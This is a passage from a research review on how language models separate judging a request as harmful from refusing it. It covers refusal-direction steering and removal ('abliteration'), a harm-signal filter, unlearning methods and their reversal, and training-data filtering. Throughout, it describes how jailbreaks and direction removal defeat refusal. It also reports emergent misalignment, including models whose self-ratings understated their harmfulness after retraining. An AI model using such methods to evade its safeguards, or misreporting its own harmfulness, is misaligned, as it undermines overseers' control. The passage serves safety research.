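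The researchers confirmed that they had counted "No" answers, because the prompt allowed only two replies. They said the direction is named for its function, which is to make the model decline or produce other words that mean refusal, depending on the context. They added that this may be shallower than true refusal. jamies then asked what would happen if the prompt didn't dictate the two answers. The researchers expected the model to sometimes ignore the question and decline, and sometimes answer with something like "No". This reply is reasonable, but it makes the refusal direction sound more like a tendency to produce certain words than a decision.

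The wording of a refusal can also change while the decision stays the same. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) took a direction from harmful requests in Gemma 2 9B and added it to another category of prompts that the model refused. The refusals then used more of the vocabulary typical of refusing harmful content, but the model still refused more than 80 per cent of the time. A random direction of the same size had little effect. Researchers who measure refusal by stock phrases could easily mistake this for a change in how often the model refuses.

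Reply inversion held up in only one of two models in a later study. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) steered Qwen2.5 14B along its harmfulness direction and reversed 33 per cent of its answers. Steering Llama 3.1 8B at first reversed 23 per cent. In a stricter test that compared the harmfulness direction with random directions of equal strength, steering reversed none of Llama's answers, and steering towards harm pushed them towards "safe".

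Steering towards and away from harm can also have unequal effects. On an even mix of harmful and harmless questions, the finished OLMo 3 model refused about 31 per cent. Maruyama and Pace raised this to nearly 100 per cent by steering towards harm, but steering away lowered it only modestly. They suggest that harmfulness is one of several inputs to refusal. Because they measured only refusals, the experiment can't show whether steering away from harm failed to change the model's judgement of harm or changed it without stopping the refusals.

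### Reading the verdict instead of the reply

If a model can judge a request harmful and still comply, a safety filter could use the judgement and ignore the reply. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks suppress the model's internal signal of refusal but leave its signal of harm strong. They built a filter called Latent Guard, which classifies a request by whether the model's activity is more like its activity on harmful requests or on harmless ones. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained as a safety filter.

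Latent Guard did about as well as Llama Guard or better, depending on the jailbreak. Its largest reported advantage was on prompts that use persuasion. With Qwen2 as the underlying model, it classified 75 per cent of these correctly, compared with 17.8 per cent for Llama Guard. Latent Guard was also good at recognising harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused, which a filter that flagged everything would misclassify.

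Latent Guard also kept working after an attempt to retrain the model to accept harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues found that the retraining changed the model's behaviour but left its internal signal of harm largely the same. This is good evidence that changing a model's behaviour needn't erase the information behind its verdicts. Latent Guard reads that information directly, so it doesn't depend on whether the model itself uses it.

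### Recognising harm while writing it

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on five families of models and extended it to the models' replies. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, using 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts to find the directions. They found a second pair of directions by averaging the activity over the first 32 tokens of each reply. The new harmfulness direction was the difference in this average between harmful and harmless replies, and the new refusal direction was the difference between refusals and harmful replies.

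They then examined three kinds of successful jailbreak. In Llama, prompts that gave the model a persona suppressed refusal but left the harm signal strong, as in the cases Zhao and colleagues described. Prompts that an automated attacker had reworded lowered the harm signal, even below its level on harmless prompts, but activated the refusal direction. Requests disguised as programming tasks activated neither.

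The model complied with the reworded prompts although the refusal direction was active, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that this direction determines whether a model refuses. The prompts also show that a jailbreak can work by causing the model to misjudge a request. Latent Guard would be less useful against such prompts because it relies on the signal they suppress.

The harm signal returned once the model began to write its reply. It was about as strong in replies to the persona and reworded prompts as in other harmful replies, and weaker in replies to the programming prompts. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognises harmful content as it generates it, even when it didn't recognise the request as harmful. This is plausible, but the direction came from comparing harmful text with harmless text, so it may partly reflect the subject of the reply. The researchers didn't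 ask the models to judge what they were writing.

The harmfulness and refusal directions in the replies differed in all five families, which also included Mistral, Phi-3 and Gemma 2. The split that Zhao and colleagues had found in the prompt varied more, and was clearest in Llama and Gemma and weakest in Mistral and Qwen. The evidence on Qwen is inconsistent, though. A separate analysis in *HARC* found cosines of 0.05 to 0.17 between Qwen's two prompt directions across most layers, but 0.69 between its two reply directions at a late layer, the reverse of the pattern in the comparison across families. These results suggest that the two signals often differ, but not that every aligned model separates them in the same place.

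Chua and colleagues also used the split to make models safer. They trained models so that harmful requests activated both directions together, in the prompt and in the reply. Across four types of jailbreak, the average success rate fell from 43 to 9 per cent in Llama and from 63 to 13 per cent in Qwen. Both models refused fewer harmless requests on one of two tests of excessive caution. Ordinary training on the same examples reduced Llama's average jailbreak success rate to 16 per cent, but the model then refused 24 per cent of the harmless requests on that test, compared with 3.5 per cent after the new method. The new method also penalised changes to the model's replies to harmless prompts, so linking the two directions may not explain all of the improvement.

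The training helped least against harmful requests disguised as programming, whose success rate fell only from 35 to 29 per cent in Llama. Chua and colleagues attribute this to the prompts lacking a harm signal that the training could link to refusal. The model had enough knowledge to produce harmful content but failed to evaluate the request, much as the models in the validation gap could add but didn't use the sum to check an answer.

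### Removing refusal and testing moral judgement

Models normally refuse requests they judge harmful. A researcher can remove refusal and test whether the judgement remains. Reblitz-Richardson did this as part of a study of four open models (OLMo 3 7B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 20B).

To find out when each ability develops, Reblitz-Richardson first compared morally loaded texts with neutral ones, such as a driver stopping to help a fallen cyclist and a driver slowing down behind a cyclist. Three sets of texts gave three directions, and Reblitz-Richardson calls the set of all their combinations a moral subspace. After 1,000 steps of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, OLMo 3's moral subspace already had a cosine of 0.869 with its final form in that stage. By the end of pretraining, the cosine was 0.999. The later training that turned OLMo 3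 into a chat model rotated the subspace by about 40 degrees but didn't rebuild it.

Reblitz-Richardson found that a probe could tell moral from neutral texts with 100 per cent accuracy at all 25 stages tested. A score that is perfect throughout can't show moral understanding growing, and Maruyama and Pace's result from an untrained network is a reason to suspect that vocabulary helps. Reblitz-Richardson also found that the moral direction worked about as well on paraphrased texts, so the model probably hadn't just memorised particular sentences, but a paraphrase can still contain morally loaded words.

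Refusal developed later. Before chat training, the difference between OLMo 3's activity on harmful and harmless requests had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with the eventual refusal direction. Matched random directions rarely exceeded 0.070, so the pretrained model had a weak precursor of refusal, and chat training built most of the rest. This history covers only OLMo 3 because the other models' training isn't as publicly documented.

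Reblitz-Richardson then removed refusal and tested moral judgement on 48 scenarios. OLMo 3's refusal rate fell from 25 per cent to zero on a set that included borderline requests. Its moral judgement accuracy was almost unchanged, at 0.73 against 0.75, a difference of about one scenario. The table gives the percentages before and after removal for three models, which were tested on a different set of harmful requests.

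| Model | Harmful requests refused | Moral judgements correct |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 57.5 → 0 | 75 → 79 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 → 0 | 87.5 → 81.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90 → 47.5 | 75 → 60.4 |

The changes in OLMo and Qwen were within the range that random removals of the same size produced. Llama got about seven more scenarios wrong, while random removals left its accuracy near 75 per cent. When Reblitz-Richardson applied the intervention at half strength, Llama got four more scenarios wrong but still refused 90 per cent of requests. In Llama, an intervention aimed at refusal damaged judgement before it reduced refusal.

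OLMo 3 shows a clear dissociation between acting on an evaluation and moral judgement. A double dissociation would also require an intervention that damages judgement and spares refusal. In a further experiment, Reblitz-Richardson removed the direction that distinguishes approving from disapproving verdicts in OLMo 3. Judgement accuracy stayed at about 75 per cent, but refusal rose from 62 to 74 per cent, while removing random directions changed no refusals. The intervention changed refusal instead of judgement, so there is no double dissociation. The same experiment also removed the refusal direction, using a different method from before, and this made OLMo refuse more often overall. The effect of removing a direction therefore also depends on the method.

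### What refusal depends on

To find out which information influences refusal, Reblitz-Richardson used pairs of similar requests, such as one for help with embezzling an employer's money and one for help with managing it honestly. In each pair, the experiment copied activity from one request into the model's processing of the other and measured how far the internal signals of refusal and judgement moved. It then repeated the copying with only the part of the activity that lay in the moral subspace. The score is

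R = (effect of copying part of the activity) / (effect of copying all of it).

For the first 23 pairs, copying everything moved the refusal signal by 0.083 and copying only the three moral directions moved it by 0.028, which gives an R of 0.34. The main analysis pooled 42 pairs and used a broader moral subspace of up to 16 directions. The table shows R as the number of directions increases.

| Directions copied | 1 | 3 | 8 | 16 |
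|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Refusal | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

As the moral subspace grew, copying it affected judgement more, but its effect on refusal stopped increasing after three directions. Copying a single harmfulness direction gave an R of 0.33 for refusal, about the same as copying any number of moral directions. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo 3 depends on a narrow signal of harm and not on most of the moral information used for judgement. About three-quarters of the information that influenced refusal lay outside the moral subspace.

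This would explain why OLMo 3 could lose refusal and keep its moral judgement, but the evidence is limited. The only confidence interval for the difference between judgement and refusal runs from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero, and Reblitz-Richardson estimates that settling the question would take about 140 pairs. The experiment also measured an internal signal, not actual refusals. OLMo 3 refused only about 17 per cent of the most harmful requests in a test that varied the user's intent, so it is a poor model for studying refusals of this kind.

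The full causal test covers only OLMo 3, and a shorter version gave a different result for Llama. In Llama, the moral subspace accounted for 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgement, while a single harmfulness direction accounted for 0.59 of the effect on refusal. Llama's refusals therefore seem to depend on broad moral information, which is consistent with Reblitz-Richardson's finding that removing refusal damaged Llama's judgement. Qwen's result fell between those of OLMo 3 and Llama and was too uncertain to classify.

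Reblitz-Richardson did not run the copying test on GPT-OSS, which writes out its reasoning before it replies, but instead started the model's reasoning with an argument about the request. An argument that a harmless request was dangerous made the model refuse in all seven cases. An argument that a harmful request was acceptable made it comply in six of ten cases, and in five of ten when the test was repeated. The sample is tiny, but the results suggest that a model's refusals can follow an evaluation in its written reasoning even when someone else supplied that evaluation.

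### Effects on decisions that involve no refusal

In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) tested whether removing refusal from a model, nicknamed "abliteration", also changes unrelated decisions. People publish many abliterated versions of open models. Fafuła compared the official versions of Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 30B with abliterated versions from a single publisher. Each model read the same analysts' notes and predicted whether a share on the Warsaw stock exchange would rise or fall in the coming week. Each of the four models made five attempts at each prediction for 60 shares over 18 weeks, giving 21,600 decisions in total.

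The official models never refused this task, so the modification had no refusals to remove. Even so, the modified Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the official version, and the modified Qwen 7.4 points more often. Both modified models used fewer words that express uncertainty when asked to argue against their own decisions. On a scale from 0 to 1, stated confidence fell by 0.008 in Gemma and rose by 0.109 in Qwen.

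The shift shows a change in the verdicts the models tend to give. It doesn't show that removing refusal made their judgement less accurate, because none of them could predict share prices. An examiner can likewise start passing more borderline answers without getting worse at telling good answers from bad ones. Fafuła's comparison also had no random control, so other changes of the same size might have made the models more optimistic too. The result is therefore better evidence that the modification has side effects than that refusal and optimism share a mechanism.

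OLMo's score could stay at 75 per cent even if its verdicts changed, because new mistakes of one kind can offset corrections of another. A convincing test of whether judgement survives should therefore report how often the model approves of wrong acts and how often it disapproves of acceptable ones, as well as its overall accuracy.

### Models that rate themselves as harmful

Training can also make a model behave badly without making it describe its behaviour as good. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on two narrow sets of bad examples: 800 trivia questions with wrong answers and 6,000 programming tasks with insecure code. Such training can cause harmful behaviour on other subjects, including insults, stereotypes and dangerous advice, an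 effect called emergent misalignment. The researchers then retrained the models on correct answers or secure code.

At each stage, they measured how harmful the models' replies were and asked the models to rate themselves. The models did this by choosing between descriptions such as "good" and "evil", giving numerical ratings, and answering an unrelated question in one of two languages, each of which stood for one of the descriptions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average self-rating of misalignment rose from 0.04 to 0.53 after the bad training and fell to 0.19 after retraining. Across 15 models, self-rated and measured harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79.

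Vaugrante and colleagues interpret this as self-awareness, but a simpler explanation could account for part of it, at least in the models trained on trivia. These models had learned to give wrong answers, and "harmful" would have been the wrong answer to a question about themselves before that training. This explanation fits the models trained on insecure code less well, since their average self-rating of harmfulness was still 0.36. But a model that has learned to play a villain might also call itself evil without assessing its behaviour.

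The self-ratings were also less reliable after retraining. The models that had learned wrong trivia now rated their harmfulness at 0.14 on average, but their measured harmfulness was still 0.43. Most of this gap came from the two smaller model sizes. An overseer relying on the self-ratings would have thought the models much safer than they were. The experiment does show that a model can behave harmfully and still call itself "harmful", so the bad training hadn't simply reversed the word's meaning for the model.

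### Is harmfulness a kind of knowledge?

These experiments separate evaluation from action to varying degrees, but not from knowledge, because none of them removed any facts from the models. When OLMo 3 stopped refusing, it presumably still contained the facts about what embezzlement is and why people object to it. The result would have been the same if its moral judgement had depended entirely on such facts.

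A model's verdict that a request is harmful may itself be largely knowledge about what people condemn. For example, a model can know that people condemn poisoning, and to judge a request to gas a neighbour, it might only have to match the request with this fact. The early development of OLMo 3's moral subspace fits this account, since the model formed it while learning to predict human-written text, before anyone trained the model to refuse.

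The differences between types of harm also fit the view that judging harm depends on knowledge about each type. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. Maruyama and Pace followed seven categories through OLMo 3's training and found that their directions never merged into one. Violence and non-violent crime stayed close to the general direction for harm, while violations of privacy stayed much further from it. Separate bodies of knowledge about weapons, fraud and privacy could produce several directions, whereas a single faculty for judging harm would more naturally produce one. However, some of this structure existed before training, so differences in vocabulary must explain part of it.

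Adding the harmfulness direction changed the model's verdict on the cake without changing any fact about cakes. This shows that the model represents the verdict in a form that researchers can alter directly. The model may still have used facts to reach its original verdict, so the result doesn't count against the account above.

Judging some requests also requires more than knowing what people condemn. The models that Chua and colleagues tested failed to register harm in requests disguised as programming tasks. The disguise can't have removed the models' knowledge of what people condemn, but they also had to recognise what each request was for. Other requests, such as the one for a stronger cleaner, require knowledge of chemistry as well.

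Removing each kind of fact should therefore have a different effect. A model that lost only the chemistry could still object to the plan to gas a neighbour. One that kept the chemistry but had never learned what people condemn might predict the gas correctly but have no basis for calling even that plan harmful.

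## Deleting knowledge from a trained model

Unlearning is one way to test these predictions. It removes chosen knowledge from a trained model, such as the chemistry of poisonous gases, and an experimenter can then check whether the model still recognises a dangerous request. This is lesion B from the invented table, which lowers knowledge and leaves judgement to be measured. Researchers have developed many ways to delete knowledge and to test whether it is gone, but they seem to have rarely asked an unlearned model to evaluate material from the deleted subject. Most of the evidence comes from models' replies to harmful requests, and those replies depend on knowledge, evaluation and refusal together.

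### Pushing activity towards a random vector

Many of these studies use RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced. The developer first collects two sets of text. The forget text covers the subject to delete, and Li and colleagues used biology papers for biosecurity. The retain text covers other things, and they used Wikipedia articles. The developer then chooses one layer of the network and draws a random vector, which stays fixed throughout training. When the model reads forget text, training pushes the activity at that layer towards the random vector. When it reads retain text, training keeps the activity close to that of a frozen copy of the original model. The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, has one term for each aim:

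L = E_forget ‖h(t) − c·u‖² + α · E_retain ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖².

Here h(t) is the model's activity at token t, h₀(t) is the frozen copy's activity, u is the random vector and c sets its length. E is the average over the text in question, and α is the weight the developer gives to preserving everything else. If the activity were just two numbers, (2, 1), and the target were (10, −5), the first term would be 64 + 36 = 100. Training would lower it by moving the activity towards the target.

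An earlier version of RMU, called CUT, compared the model's activity on sentences such as "You are a novice at bioterrorism" and "You are an expert at bioterrorism", and pushed the activity on forget text in the direction of the novice. A novice can't design a pathogen but can usually tell that someone else is trying to. RMU pushes the activity towards a random vector, which doesn't represent a novice, so there is no particular reason to expect it to preserve a novice's judgement.

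### What a score near chance shows

Li and colleagues tested the result with a benchmark they call the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP. It has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. To avoid publishing dangerous material, the experts who wrote it asked about precursors and components of the most hazardous knowledge. Instead of having the model write a reply, the researchers count whichever letter it finds most probable out of A, B, C and D as its answer, so guessing scores 25 per cent.

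CUT lowered the score of Zephyr 7B, an open chat model, from 65.5 to 29.3 per cent on biology and from 42.9 to 24.9 per cent on cybersecurity. The model's score on a general exam fell only from 58.5 to 57.0 per cent. RMU also brought the WMDP scores close to chance. Both versions also lowered accuracy on introductory virology and computer security, so they removed more than intended.

A multiple-choice score near 25 per cent shows that the model no longer picks the right answer much more often than it would by guessing. It doesn't show what the model would write if asked the question without options. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) compared 12 unlearning methods and found that models with the same multiple-choice score could differ significantly in their open-ended answers. The score also doesn't measure whether the model would recognise a request for the same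 information as dangerous.

Li and colleagues looked for leftover knowledge in two other ways. They trained a probe to pick the right option from the activity at each layer, and it did only slightly better than guessing. They also ran an automated jailbreak on Yi 34B, a larger model, with one question from biology and one from cybersecurity. The attack extracted the answers from the original model in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500. One would expect both results whether the facts were gone or were still there but covered by noise. The gibberish suggests noise, because someone who knows no virology can still reply in sentences.

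### Suppression and erasure

Unlearning can erase knowledge or only suppress it, leaving it in the network but stopping it from reaching the output in the usual way. RMU probably suppresses knowledge, because Li and colleagues found it enough to change the weights of the chosen layer and the two before it, so any facts stored in other layers must still be there. Their probes failed to recover the knowledge, which they took as evidence that it was not just hidden. But *ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, 2026) cites earlier work that largely undid RMU, either by training the model further or by removing directions from its activations. Further training might teach the facts again, but removing directions does not, so any facts that return after directions are removed must have survived RMU.

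Suppression would make either outcome of the reverse lesion hard to interpret. Suppose an unlearned model can't say which cleaning products react, but still warns a user who wants to mix them for a stronger cleaner. If the chemistry was erased, the warning shows that the model can judge the request without it. But if the chemistry was only suppressed, the model may still have used it to judge the request.

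If the model gives no warning, it may have lost a fact that the verdict depended on. But RMU replaces the model's activity on chemical text with something close to noise, so the model may instead have been unable to read the request, which is itself chemical text. An experimenter could check this by explaining the reaction in the prompt. If the model lacked only the fact, it should then recognise the danger, much as the judges in *No Free Labels* improved when they received a reference answer, whereas a model that couldn't process the text would still miss it.

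Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, propose a standard for erasure. After removal, a model should be as uncertain about a fact as if it had never trained on it. They measure uncertainty by entropy,

H = −Σ p · ln p,

where the sum runs over the possible answers and p is the probability of each. One of their examples is the birthplace of the historian Wilhelm Wattenbach, which is Rantzau. With three options, a model that knew nothing would give each a probability of a third, for an entropy of 1.10. Some unlearning methods instead teach the model a false answer to compete with the true one. If a model gave 0.45 to Rantzau, 0.45 to the false answer and 0.10 to the third option, its entropy would be only 0.95, and it would have narrowed the choice to two.

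Sun and colleagues test for the same fact with an open-ended question ("Where was he born?"), a yes-or-no question ("Was he born in Rantzau?") and a multiple-choice question. They report that models trained on false alternatives to a fact often don't give the fact when asked the open-ended question, but reveal it on the other two. Their own method trains a model to give equal probability to every option on several hundred multiple-choice questions about a person. After this training, Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer 92.7 per cent of open-ended questions about the people it was meant to forget. Its uncertainty on multiple-choice questions was close to that of random guessing, but this is weak evidence of erasure because the training had rewarded that result.

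Newer methods still have this problem. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) weaken selected MLP neurons in *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning*, but they acknowledge that other parts of the model may represent the same knowledge.

### Asking about one fact in several ways

The three questions about Wattenbach could also test whether a model can still judge an answer it can no longer recall. To answer "Was he born in Rantzau?", the model has to judge a proposed answer, while the open question requires it to recall the fact. Sun and colleagues use this difference to detect leftover knowledge, which is probably the right interpretation. Gekhman and colleagues had found that models could recognise facts they failed to recall, even when nobody had tried to remove those facts. So a model that fails the open question but passes the yes-or-no one doesn't show that evaluation is separate from knowledge.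 The gap between its performance on the two kinds of question would at least have to be larger than it was before unlearning.

Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, report results for several kinds of question. They wrote several questions about each of a number of claims from published papers and divided the questions into two sets. They trained a model to get one set, the forget questions, wrong and tested it on both. If training had removed a claim, the model should also have failed the other questions about it. The table shows the percentage of questions OLMo 3 7B got wrong about 170 computer science claims, after training with a method that raises the model's error on the forget questions and lowers it on others.

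| Kind of question | Questions used in training | Other questions on the same claims |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 15.2 | 6.5 |
| True or false | 67.3 | 0.0 |
| Fill in the blank | 38.6 | 17.3 |
| Does this reason explain this assertion? | 50.6 | 17.6 |

In the first column, accuracy fell far more on true-or-false questions than on multiple-choice questions, but this may not show a dissociation. A model that had lost the claims would get about half of the true-or-false questions wrong. This one got two-thirds wrong, which suggests that it still had the information and had learned to reverse its answers. It might also have learned to answer "False" more often, since the right answer was "True" in all three failed true-or-false questions that the researchers print as examples.

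The second column rules out any conclusion about recall and verdicts. The model got 11.8 per cent of all the other questions wrong, compared with 10.8 per cent before the training. Paul and colleagues, who did not test RMU, conclude that current methods suppress particular wordings and leave the underlying claim in place.

The researchers also observed that, on the questions about reasons, the models often judged correctly that the assertion and the reason were both true, but wrongly denied that the reason explained the assertion. The intervention was meant to remove facts, but here it apparently left them in place and harmed the models' judgement of how they relate. This is only a hint, because the researchers don't say how often it happened or compare it with the effect of random changes to the model.

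Tests of verdicts can also mislead when a model doesn't answer in the required format. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) asked models to answer "Yes", "No" or "Unknown" to questions about facts close to the deleted ones. Most answers survived, but some unlearned models occasionally stopped following the instructions and gave none of the three. Scoring such replies as wrong would confuse a failure to follow instructions with a loss of judgement. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions with "I don't know" as a fifth option, so a model that lacks the fact doesn't have to guess.

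### Hazardous requests after unlearning

*SoSBench* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on how unlearned models respond to dangerous requests. The benchmark has 3,000 requests for hazardous help in six sciences. Many use a technical term in place of a familiar name, such as a chemical formula instead of "TNT", so that recognising the danger takes specialist knowledge. The table gives the percentage of replies that GPT-5 judged to break a safety policy, before and after RMU.

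| Model | Biology | Chemistry | All six sciences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 93.0 → 87.0 | 75.0 → 77.8 | 90.3 → 89.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 79.2 → 57.2 | 67.0 → 65.8 | 80.6 → 77.5 |

The overall gains were small and came from biology. In both models, the average over the other five sciences rose slightly. Jiang and colleagues describe the models as having also unlearned chemistry, but the models that Li and colleagues released had unlearned only biology and cybersecurity. If Jiang and colleagues used those models, that would explain why chemistry barely changed.

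Mixtral's harmful replies on biology fell by 22 points, which could mean that the model refused more often, tried to help but got the biology wrong, or produced nonsense. The judge's instructions listed only two kinds of acceptable reply, both of them refusals, so they had no category for a model that was willing to help but lacked the knowledge. The original Zephyr also complied with nine requests in ten, which makes it a poor subject for testing whether unlearning damages a model's ability to recognise what it should refuse.

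In a separate pilot study of five models, Jiang and colleagues tried to distinguish ignorance from refusal. When a model had given a harmless reply, they asked it whether it knew enough to answer harmless questions involving the same scientific terms. The models usually answered yes, so the researchers concluded that most harmless replies came from safety training and only a few from ignorance. This is plausible, but it depends on the models' reports of their own knowledge. A model may also be able to answer harmless questions about a term and still lack the knowledge the harmful request required.

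Kale and Harris come closer to testing judgement within a deleted subject. ConceptGuard contains 2,583 pairs of examples, each showing a harmful and a harmless use of the same concept, such as encryption or social engineering. The researchers trained models on both kinds, then used unlearning to remove the harmful ones. An LLM judge scored replies to new requests from 0 to 1, rating helpfulness on harmless requests and harm on harmful ones. A model's contextual separation is the difference between its average helpfulness and harm scores.

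For Llama 3.1 8B, separation was −0.06 after training on both kinds of example. Unlearning with RMU raised it to 0.31, with a helpfulness of 0.52 and a harm score of 0.21. A version trained only on the harmless examples reached 0.62. Kale and Harris conclude that unlearning separates harmful from harmless uses only partially. But separation measures what a model writes, so it doesn't show whether the model can tell the two uses apart. The version that scored 0.62 never learned the harmful replies, so it may have been no better at judging requests. Kale and Harris also point out that the trained models may have relied on differences in style, because GPT-3.5 wrote the harmful examples and GPT-5 wrote the harmless ones.

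None of these tests measured whether an unlearned model can tell if a request about the deleted subject is harmful. A model that gives few harmful replies could therefore have good judgement, poor judgement or none.

### How unlearning spreads

Unlearning can also target harmful replies on many subjects rather than one. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, applied several methods to 100 harmful requests and their answers, then tested the models on 100 others. With ten hand-written jailbreaks, Llama 3.1 8B originally gave harmful answers to 67.8 per cent of the new requests. Training it only to refuse the first 100 lowered this to 54.3 per cent, while RMU lowered it to 0.5 per cent. In Mistral 7B, RMU lowered the rate from 74.2 to 14.6 per cent.

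Zhang and colleagues call this a ripple effect and say that a model that unlearns theft may also unlearn bomb-making. They found that harmful answers on different subjects produce similar activity inside the model, and that many share phrases such as "Here are some steps". These similarities explain how the effect could spread, but they also make it doubtful that the models forgot how to make bombs. One method, Safe Unlearning, lowers the probability of harmful answers and also trains refusals. After this training, Llama no longer tended to suggest a VPN for downloading pirated files without getting caught, but when asked about legal uses of a VPN, it still explained that a VPN hides the user's location. It gave useful answers to 97 of 100 harmless questions related to the deleted material.

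The model therefore lost a kind of reply but kept much of the knowledge behind it. The effect seems to depend on the model already distinguishing harmful text from harmless text. That makes it closer to the steering experiments on harm and refusal than to a removal of facts. If so, the effect should be weaker where the model doesn't detect the harm, and Zhang and colleagues found roughly this. They attacked Llama after Safe Unlearning, using 15 requests from each of 16 categories of risk. The method did worse on subtle harms, such as sorting people's profiles by nationality, and on requests whose harm depends on context, such as building a chemical sprayer. It also did worse on requests with many possible harmful answers, such as an article that denies the scale of a genocide.

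Safe Unlearning also made Llama refuse 29.6 per cent of 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, up from 4 per cent. With RMU, it refused 11.6 per cent. The model may have become worse at telling harmless requests from harmful ones, or just more cautious about both. Asking it directly whether each request was harmful would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but the study measured only how it replied to the requests.

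### Training knowledge into removable weights

A cleaner deletion would remove the weights that hold the knowledge. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to prepare for this during training, a form of knowledge localisation called selective gradient masking. The researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for biology. Articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved weights. For about a tenth of the other articles, the model had to predict the text with the reserved weights switched off, so that it learned to work without them. The remaining articles trained the whole model as usual. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

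Labels are never complete. For example, an article on medicine may contain plenty of biology. Shilov and colleagues trained a smaller model on stories in English and Spanish, with the aim of removing the Spanish, and measured how much the rest of the network learned from unlabelled Spanish text. When they left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled, the weights that remained after the removal had learned only as much Spanish as a normal model would from 965,000 tokens. Once the labelled text began concentrating Spanish in the reserved weights, unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed those weights too.

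To test whether the knowledge was only suppressed, they retrained the biology models on a mixture of biology and other text. A model unlearned with RMU recovered its original performance on biology after 50 steps. The model with the reserved weights removed took 350 steps, as long as a model that had trained without biology or related subjects. Slow relearning is much better evidence of erasure than a multiple-choice score near chance, although it can't prove that nothing remained. The method also slightly weakened the model on general text, where it did about as well as an ordinary model trained with 5 per cent less computing power.

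Shilov and colleagues measured removal by how badly the model predicted biology text. Their models were too small for meaningful results on tests such as WMDP, and the main experiments didn't test whether the models could recognise a dangerous request or refuse one. A larger model trained this way would suit the reverse lesion, because a single training run produces the same network with and without the knowledge. An experimenter could give both versions the request for a stronger cleaner, once as the user wrote it and once with the reaction explained. If the verdict depends on the chemistry, the version without that knowledge should miss the danger in the original request but recognise it once the reaction is explained. Both versions should object to gassing the neighbour either way. A control that removes random weights would need care, since the model has learned to work without its reserved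 weights but not without an equal number of others.

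## Withholding data before training

A developer can also limit what a model knows by data filtering, which removes chosen text from the training data before training begins. Filters always miss some text, but facts that were never in the training data can't remain hidden in the model, so the effect on judgement should be easier to interpret than after unlearning. Developers already filter data for other purposes. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model whose developers removed "not safe for work" content and sensitive personal information before training, then taught it to behave safely in a separate stage.

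Experiments seem to disagree about how filtering training data affects a model's ability to evaluate. Filtering out toxic text made models worse at recognising toxicity. Filtering out medical text left models hardly able to answer medical questions, but they could still tell medical text from other text, and one of them learned to refuse medical questions more readily than a model trained on unfiltered data.

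### Filtering out toxic text

For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on different selections of text. They measured toxicity with the Perspective API, a classifier that scores a document from 0 to 1 by how likely it is to contain profanity, insults, threats or attacks on people's identity. They removed every document above a chosen score and trained a new model on what was left. They also tried an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents, and a word filter, which removed any document containing a word from a list of obscenities.

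The researchers then trained each model further on labelled examples of toxic and harmless text and tested it on new examples from four collections. They also measured how much toxic text each pretrained model produced. The table gives average percentage changes relative to a model pretrained on all of C4, a large collection of web pages.

| Documents removed | Share of text kept (%) | Recognising toxicity | Producing toxic text |
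|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic | 92.2 | +1.4 | +15.6 |
| None | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Score above 0.9 | 94.9 | −0.9 | −9.0 |
| Score above 0.7 | 85.8 | −1.6 | −23.8 |
| Score above 0.5 | 75.8 | −1.8 | −35.0 |
| Score above 0.3 | 60.8 | −5.2 | −52.1 |
| Any listed obscenity | 78.6 | −1.8 | −25.6 |

Models trained on a smaller amount of toxic text produced less of it, but they were also worse at recognising it. The strictest filter reduced recognition by far the most, mainly on deliberately difficult examples. On the hardest test the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6, while on ToxiGen, which contains statements about minority groups, it fell only from 91.1 to 90.2. The small changes in the table are less certain, because Longpre and colleagues report two sets of scores for unfiltered C4 that differ by 1.9 points on one of the four tests. On the Pile, a more varied collection of text, the strictest filter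 lowered recognition by 2.7 per cent.

The strictest filter also removed 39 per cent of C4, and the model got worse at answering questions unrelated to toxicity. Some of the loss in toxicity recognition could therefore come from training on less text. But when Longpre and colleagues removed the 54 per cent of C4 that looked too unlike books and Wikipedia, toxicity recognition rose by 1.8 per cent. This isn't a perfect control, because models probably learn less from low-quality text, but it suggests that the kind of text removed matters as well as the amount.

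Before the test, all these models were trained on the same examples, labelled by whether people call them toxic. This training was evidently not enough to make up for what the models had missed in pretraining.

### Adding toxic text

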